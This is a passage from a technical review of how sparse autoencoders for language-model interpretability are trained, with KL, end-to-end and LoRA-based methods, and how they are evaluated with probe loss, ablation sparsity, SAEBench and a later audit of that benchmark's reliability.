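Braun and colleagues raise an objection to their own method based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had been using the cross-entropy increase to judge SAEs, so an SAE trained to lower a closely related quantity might score well without being better. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. On this view, KL divergence, cross-entropy and later-layer reconstruction error all approximate what researchers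 want, so it is right to optimise them directly.

The reply is convincing about the SAE's output, because an SAE that ruins the model's predictions cannot explain them. But the score measures the output as a whole, while researchers interpret the latents one by one. The experiment with seeds found different sets of latents with nearly the same score, and it is hard to see how each set could be the model's own features. The main benefit of the later-layer terms was to restrict how the SAE could reach its score. They are not simply another measure of performance explained, since at layer 6 they made the increase in cross-entropy somewhat larger at roughly equal L0.

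An SAE can score well downstream without a fully learned dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues held directions near their random starting values and came close to the scores of trained ReLU SAEs. Braun and colleagues also tested whether spliced models still preferred the correct verb in sentences such as "The athletes that the managers like do". When a relative clause separated subject and verb, the local SAE at layer 6 preserved 79% of the model's preference and the SAE with later-layer terms preserved 96%. When a phrase such as "near the cars" separated them, the local SAE preserved 96% and the other 79%. No training method did consistently better on this task, even those with lower average loss.

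In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either squared error or KL divergence. They scored the latents' interpretability and checked whether any single latent could identify attributes of a user, such as marital status. The KL-trained SAEs captured relevant information with fewer active latents, but their interpretability levelled off at around 72 million training tokens, and their coverage of user attributes got worse with more data. SAEs trained on squared error gained much more from raising the number of active latents from 16 to 50. Huang and colleagues suggest that KL may be too "easy" an objective, giving the SAE little further signal once the predictions are roughly right. Their largest run used only 144 million tokens, so the decline might not persist in longer training.

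Goodhart's law is thus a serious objection to training on KL alone. The objection is weaker when the loss also penalizes the SAE for deviating from the model's activations, as in the method Karvonen proposed in 2025, which also uses less compute.

### Adapting the language model around a fixed SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adjusted the language model instead of the SAE. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product $AB$ of two narrow trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$. With a rank of 64, the product can change the layer's output in at most 64 independent directions. They inserted a trained SAE into the model and trained only the adapters, minimising the KL divergence from the original model. For SAEs that do not fix the number of active latents, they adapted only the layers after the SAE, because adapters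 before it could have changed that number.

Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap for published SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. The percentage was highest for the sparsest SAEs and the larger language models, which started with wider gaps. Loss fell on average but rose on 37% of tokens.

The method was also much faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B, an end-to-end TopK SAE took 243 hours to bring the spliced model's loss down to 2.57, while a locally trained SAE with adapters took 12 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapters were 2 to 10 times faster, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss (2.67 compared with 2.70). The end-to-end SAEs may not have finished converging after more than a week of training, so it is unclear which method would be better with unlimited compute.

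Chen and colleagues checked for the alternative-route problem and did not find it. With adapters, the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than without them. The drawback is that the adapters slightly change the model being studied. Even with the SAE removed, the adapted Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 70.0% before. Anyone using the adapted model to explain the released one has to assume that the adapters did not change the behaviour in question.

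### A short fine-tune at the end of training

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) keeps the model fixed and changes only the last stage of SAE training. The SAE first trains on MSE as usual, then on KL and MSE together for the final 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of the tokens typically used in training.

Combining the two is awkward because their sizes can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. Karvonen rescales the KL term on every batch:

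$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

If the MSE is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then $\alpha$ is 200, and both terms and the loss equal 2. The loss stays the same size as the original MSE, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training should keep its relative weight. In practice, L0 drifted slightly in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen added a small automatic correction to the penalty.

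The scale factor has to count as a constant when one computes the gradient. Otherwise $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ is simply the MSE again and KL drops out of the loss. With $\alpha$ constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{\nabla\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}} + \frac{\nabla\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right),$$

so a 1% reduction in KL counts exactly as much as a 1% reduction in MSE. Keeping the MSE term cost almost nothing. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave virtually the same validation loss but a significantly worse MSE.

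This short stage cut the cross-entropy gap by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen compared it with training on KL and MSE from the start, using 500 million tokens and SAEs with 65,000 latents. This baseline includes the MSE at the SAE's own layer, so it differs from both of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end losses. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the fine-tuned SAE matched or beat the baseline in about half the time. With only 20, the fine-tuned SAE did worse and had not converged, which suggests that very sparse SAEs need longer fine-tuning or a different learning rate.

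Training SAEs locally can take far less than half the compute of training them end to end. End-to-end training needs about four times the compute of a forward pass, and it has to run the whole model, while local training can stop at the SAE's layer. Local training can also reuse the same activations for several SAEs. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training uses up to 48 times as much compute to collect activations as local training does.

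### One easily corrected error?

Several quite different corrections each reduced the gap, but combining them helped little. A small linear layer or network inserted after the SAE achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning on its own, but added almost nothing to an already fine-tuned SAE. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on MSE share a common error that is easy to correct.

Non-additivity alone is not strong evidence for this, because the methods might instead be approaching the same limit, set by the information missing from the sparse latents. Better evidence is that small corrections produce most of the improvement. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the fine-tune's benefit, and Chen and colleagues obtained 88% of their improvement by adapting only the first layer after the SAE.

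Nobody has yet identified the error. One candidate is poor handling of the direction in which activations vary most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a design that routes this direction around the SAE and adds it back. This reduced the cross-entropy increase by 44% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 4.7% on Gemma-2-2B, the model in most of Karvonen's experiments. Poor handling of this direction is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation on Gemma-2-2B.

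### Similar loss, lower benchmark scores

Karvonen also tested the SAEs on SAEBench, a suite that measures whether latents match known concepts and can be used to change the model's behaviour selectively. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs substantially better at single-latent probing and fact editing, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. Its effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent.

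The fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several tests, including fact editing and the removal of misleading cues, even though their cross-entropy was comparable. Their latents may be worse, as one would expect if the KL term lets an SAE reproduce the output with directions that the model itself doesn't use. Alternatively, Karvonen suggests that the model's real representations may be more entangled than human concepts, in which case an SAE that represents them accurately would score badly on tests built around those concepts.

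The gap could also be a training artefact. KL training has to process tokens in order, which makes the examples in each batch more alike than the shuffled activations that local training normally uses. But Karvonen trained the compared SAEs on identically ordered data, so the lack of shuffling cannot explain the gap unless it hurts KL training more than local training. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning also made little difference.

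The first reading has somewhat more support. If end-to-end training found the model's true but entangled features, independent runs should find the same ones, but Braun and colleagues' pure KL runs did not. Labels alone also don't easily explain the poor results on fact editing, because that test measures changes in the model's output. Neither point is decisive. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had an MSE term that may have stabilised them, and he reports no comparison across seeds. Work in 2026 also found two of the benchmark's tests unreliable.

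### When the extra training is worth its cost

The strongest argument for these methods comes from circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how latents at different layers combine to produce an output. The part of the activation that the SAE misses becomes an "error node", which nobody can interpret. Karvonen notes that this node is often among the largest contributors to the output. Training on KL specifically reduces the errors that affect predictions, so it should reduce the node's influence even where MSE hardly improves. However, neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues tested whether their methods yield more faithful circuits.

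The short fine-tune is the natural choice for a circuit that needs one SAE at a time, since it takes little compute and leaves the language model unchanged. Splicing in many SAEs at once is harder because their errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues' adapters reduced the model's loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78. An improvement that large may justify working with a slightly altered model.

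Full end-to-end training is harder to justify. It makes most sense for very sparse SAEs, where the short fine-tune performed worse, or for small models, where the compute required is tolerable. In both cases, it is preferable to include the later-layer terms. Researchers who mainly want to label latents or use them as detectors have little reason to train end-to-end, and even the short fine-tune is risky for them unless they test it on their own task.

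Developers have adopted the idea cautiously. On 19 December, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they fine-tuned "a select few" of the SAEs end to end after ordinary training, using Karvonen's loss with an adjustable weight on the KL term. The paper doesn't report separate results for these SAEs, and no folder is labelled end-to-end in *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google's download page for one of the models. The release therefore offers little evidence about whether the fine-tuning helped.

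In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on whichever layer most influenced the prediction of each token, and found that splicing it in could lower cross-entropy below the original model's. Using a KL fine-tuning experiment as a control, they argued that this effect came from the choice of layers rather than the SAE's architecture. The lower cross-entropy may not mean that the SAE is faithful to the original model, because their procedure uses the correct next token to decide which layer to replace.

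## Testing the features themselves with probes, ablations and benchmark suites

Downstream loss evaluates the SAE's output as a whole. Testing a single latent requires examining when it is active, or changing it and measuring the effect. Gao and colleagues proposed a test of each kind.

### Probe loss

If a good SAE ought to find a certain feature, such as sentiment or the language of a text, one can check whether any latent tracks it. Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets in which every example has a yes-or-no label $y$. For each dataset they fitted a logistic probe to every latent separately and kept the lowest loss:

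$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the activation function, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's two parameters, and $\sigma$ converts $wz_i + b$ into a probability. If half the examples are positive, a latent unrelated to the label has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A latent that takes only two values, high on 90% of the positive examples and low on 90% of the negative ones, has a loss of 0.325.

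On GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally had lower probe loss. TopK SAEs usually did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than probes on single entries of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the probe loss improved throughout training even though the SAEs never saw the labels.

The measure takes little compute, but it relies on concepts chosen in advance. A latent for a feature that nobody labeled adds nothing to the score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and call the measure "quite noisy". Another weakness is that taking the minimum over all latents gives a wider SAE more chances of a good match by luck. The formula also omits the decoder.

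### Ablation sparsity

Ablation sparsity starts from the hypothesis that a natural feature affects only a small part of the model's output. Gao and colleagues set one latent to zero at one token and recorded how much every logit changed at that position and the following ones. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ positions, this gives $V \cdot T$ numbers. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $v$ is the resulting vector, the score is

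$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2.$$

The squared ratio is an effective number of affected logits, and dividing by $VT$ turns it into a fraction. With one position and a vocabulary of four tokens, if the ablation changes the logits by $(4,0,0,0)$, the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms are both 4 and the score is $1/4 = 0.25$. If it changes them by $(1,1,-1,-1)$, the $L_1$ norm is 4, the $L_2$ norm is 2, and the score is $4/4 = 1$. Subtracting the median reduces a change of $(1,1,1,1)$ to zero.

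For SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16 positions, latents scored 10–14%. Single entries of the residual stream scored 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes. The latents' effects are therefore much more concentrated, but 10% of the vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens at every position.

Larger values of $k$ gave sparser effects until $k$ reached 512, where the trend reversed. At $k = 512$, the number of active latents is close to the activation vector's 768 entries, and many latents are active on a large share of tokens.

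The hypothesis that good features affect few logits is also open to doubt. A feature for "this text is in French" should change thousands of logits, so a latent that captured it perfectly would score worse than one that responded to a single French phrase.

### Downstream loss computed from explanations

Gao and colleagues also tested whether short token patterns can explain when a latent is active. The test showed that automated explanations are often too broad. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier method still gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". That method based its scores mostly on whether explanations included the cases where the latent was active, and penalised them little for including others.

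"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" combines explanation with downstream loss. It predicts each latent's activation from token patterns, decodes the predictions, and measures GPT-2 small's loss when the result replaces the original activations. Wider and sparser SAEs did better on this measure, which requires latents to be both explainable and useful for prediction. This is the most direct extension of downstream loss to single latents, although token patterns are too simple to describe many latents.

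Up to a point, making SAEs less sparse by raising $k$ improved probe loss and ablation sparsity but made latents harder to explain with token patterns. Choosing an SAE by any one of these measures therefore partly determines how sparse it will be.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight tests in one suite, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000.

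| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the damage from zero ablation the spliced-in SAE avoids |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a short description |
| Sparse probing | How well a probe on one, two or five latents identifies a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How much of a general feature the SAE represents through more specific latents |
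| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave other facts intact |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology and little else |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing one class's latents damages that class's classifier more than the others |

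SCR, for instance, starts with a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. The researcher zeroes the latents most closely related to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. If this raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is $15/30 = 0.5$.

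Feature absorption shows why downstream loss cannot identify good latents. Suppose the activation for the token "short" is $s + h$, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ is everything else about the word. One dictionary has latents for $s$ and $h$ and uses both. Another has latents for $s$ and $s + h$, and uses only the $s + h$ latent on this token. Both reproduce the activation exactly, so MSE and KL divergence are zero, but the second dictionary has a lower L0. It would therefore look better on a plot of downstream loss against L0, even though its "starts with S" latent is off on a word that starts with S.

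### Better loss recovered, worse latents

Matryoshka SAEs make absorption harder. Their training loss divides the latents into nested groups, for example the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and requires each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the latent for "short" lies outside the smallest group, that group's error rises when the "starts with S" latent is off on the token "short". General concepts therefore tend to end up in the early latents, though overall reconstruction is somewhat worse.

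Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs rank differently on loss recovered than on tests of their features. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, in the usual range of L0, the Matryoshka design had the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but it came fifth of seven on loss recovered at an L0 below 100. The ReLU design came last on loss recovered, yet wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best of all at single-latent probing.

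Width had a similar effect. For every design, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. In Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, greater width also improved loss recovered and worsened absorption.

These results count against downstream loss as well as MSE, because loss recovered is a downstream measure. Choosing SAEs by downstream loss instead of MSE would still favour those with more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve of reconstruction quality against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

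The advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. Absorption scores can also depend on details of training. In *SAEBench*, the suite's online announcement, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After improving the training method, they found that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption, and they attributed the earlier result to a large number of latents that were never active.

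### An audit of the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), written by a SAEBench co-author, audits the reliability of SAEBench's scores for automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original probing version uses 5 datasets, and the later sae-probes uses 113. The audit does not cover absorption or unlearning.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. To see whether the tests can distinguish between SAEs, he trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. The signal-to-noise ratio below compares the spread in scores across these four SAEs with the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The last column comes from synthetic data, where the true features are known.

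| Test | Variation between seeds | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | – | 14.2 | – |
| KL score | – | 10.4 | – |
| Cross-entropy score | – | 8.4 | – |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.2% | 5.4–6.6 | – |
| Probing, 5 datasets | 0.3–1.2% | 1.8–4.2 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.2% | 2.6 | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 1.8 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 4.4% | 3.5–3.9 | 0.65 |
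| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 39% | 1.1–1.6 | −0.03 |

The noise determines how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to be informative. The threshold is 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents zeroed, which is almost as large as the average TPP score of 0.094.

Some scores also got worse as the SAEs trained. TPP fell on all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin treats these declines as a clear failure of the tests, but they are not conclusive on their own, since longer training could make some latents worse, for instance by increasing absorption. The synthetic data are more direct evidence.

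In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. Many features form hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on these activations, then matched each latent to a different true feature and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents had exactly the directions and activations of 4,096 true features. At the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents zeroed, the correlation between SCR and the true quality of the directions was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. At its standard setting, TPP had no correlation with the quality of the directions. Its correlation was −0.69 with a different measure, based on whether latents are active at the same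 times as their features.

Sparse probing did much better, but its scores saturate too early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The synthetic test used its own 92 probing tasks, so it is stronger evidence for probing in general than for the 113-dataset version.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

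Researchers usually want to compare small changes to a design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. A share above 0.20 was very unlikely to arise by chance. Only seven of 34 scores passed:

- MSE, explained variance and the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations, with shares of about 0.4
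- the fraction of latents that are ever active, with 0.78
- sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's combined score, with 0.25 to 0.27

The paper calls the first four of these scores "core reconstruction metrics", although the fraction of active latents does not measure reconstruction. Neither downstream measure passed. Cross-entropy had a share of 0.16 and KL divergence 0.12, which Chanin counts as weak evidence of a difference. His summary table still lists MSE, explained variance, KL and cross-entropy as the core measures to report by default. That advice is reasonable for SAEs that differ substantially, because both downstream measures distinguished those SAEs better than any test of latents did.

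A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. The same variant scored best on MSE, KL divergence and cross-entropy with every seed, but a different variant scored best every time on probing with five latents across the 113 datasets. MSE separates SAEs more consistently than any test of latents in the audit, but that makes it a precise measure of reconstruction, not of latent quality.

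Another of Chanin's checks shows why probing cannot replace downstream loss either. He shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but wrote the wrong direction into the output. Both kinds of probing and automated interpretability gave almost the same scores as before, because they depend only on the encoder. But the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Splicing in this SAE would ruin the model's predictions, so downstream loss would reveal the fault.

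He also replaced the SAE's weights with random ones, keeping L0 the same. Probing accuracy on the 113 datasets was still 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the original SAE. This result, like the one Korznikov and colleagues got with random dictionaries, shows that a probing score means little without a random baseline.

### Which SAEBench results hold up

The audit recommends against using SCR and TPP, two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs led. SAEBench's main results zero 20 latents, and on the main synthetic model SCR tended to give better dictionaries lower scores only when more than 20 were zeroed. But on a variant whose features were active more often, the correlation between SCR and dictionary quality was slightly negative (−0.10) with 10 latents zeroed, though that figure comes from only five trained SAEs. The finding that most designs get worse at SCR as they get wider therefore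 deserves little weight.

The Matryoshka lead on RAVEL is more reliable because the combined score was stable and rose during training. The absorption results are unaudited, but Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% for Matryoshka SAEs, which are too large to be the kind of noise Chanin found elsewhere. The "short" example also gives a clear reason to expect such an advantage.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide independent evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction error. On their synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more of the variance while their latents got worse. Because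 the synthetic data doesn't come from a language model, these results can't show whether downstream loss is also a poor measure. The evidence against downstream loss comes mainly from SAEBench's results on RAVEL and absorption.

Different tests rank similar SAE designs inconsistently. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.44 when the SAEs differed greatly, but only 0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants, so which variant ranked first depended largely on the choice of test.

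### Scores and practical usefulness

Even a reliable score for latents may not predict whether they are useful. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared SAEBench's automated interpretability score with success at steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards a concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

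Wang and colleagues then found that a latent's effect on the output was a better guide for steering than how easily one could describe the latent. Selecting latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance vanished.

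Simple methods that don't use an SAE often do even better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that logistic regression on the activations outperformed SAE probes, including when data were scarce or labels were wrong. He also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that SAE steering worked less well than prompting or steering along the difference between two average activations.

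Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on synthetic data in which every feature is a single direction by construction. Logistic probes detected the features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. This gap cannot be explained by the common defence that language models may not represent concepts as single directions, in which case no SAE could find them. Some gap is unsurprising, because the probes had labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, and the SAEs had neither. But the result means that anyone who already has labels for a concept should try a probe first.
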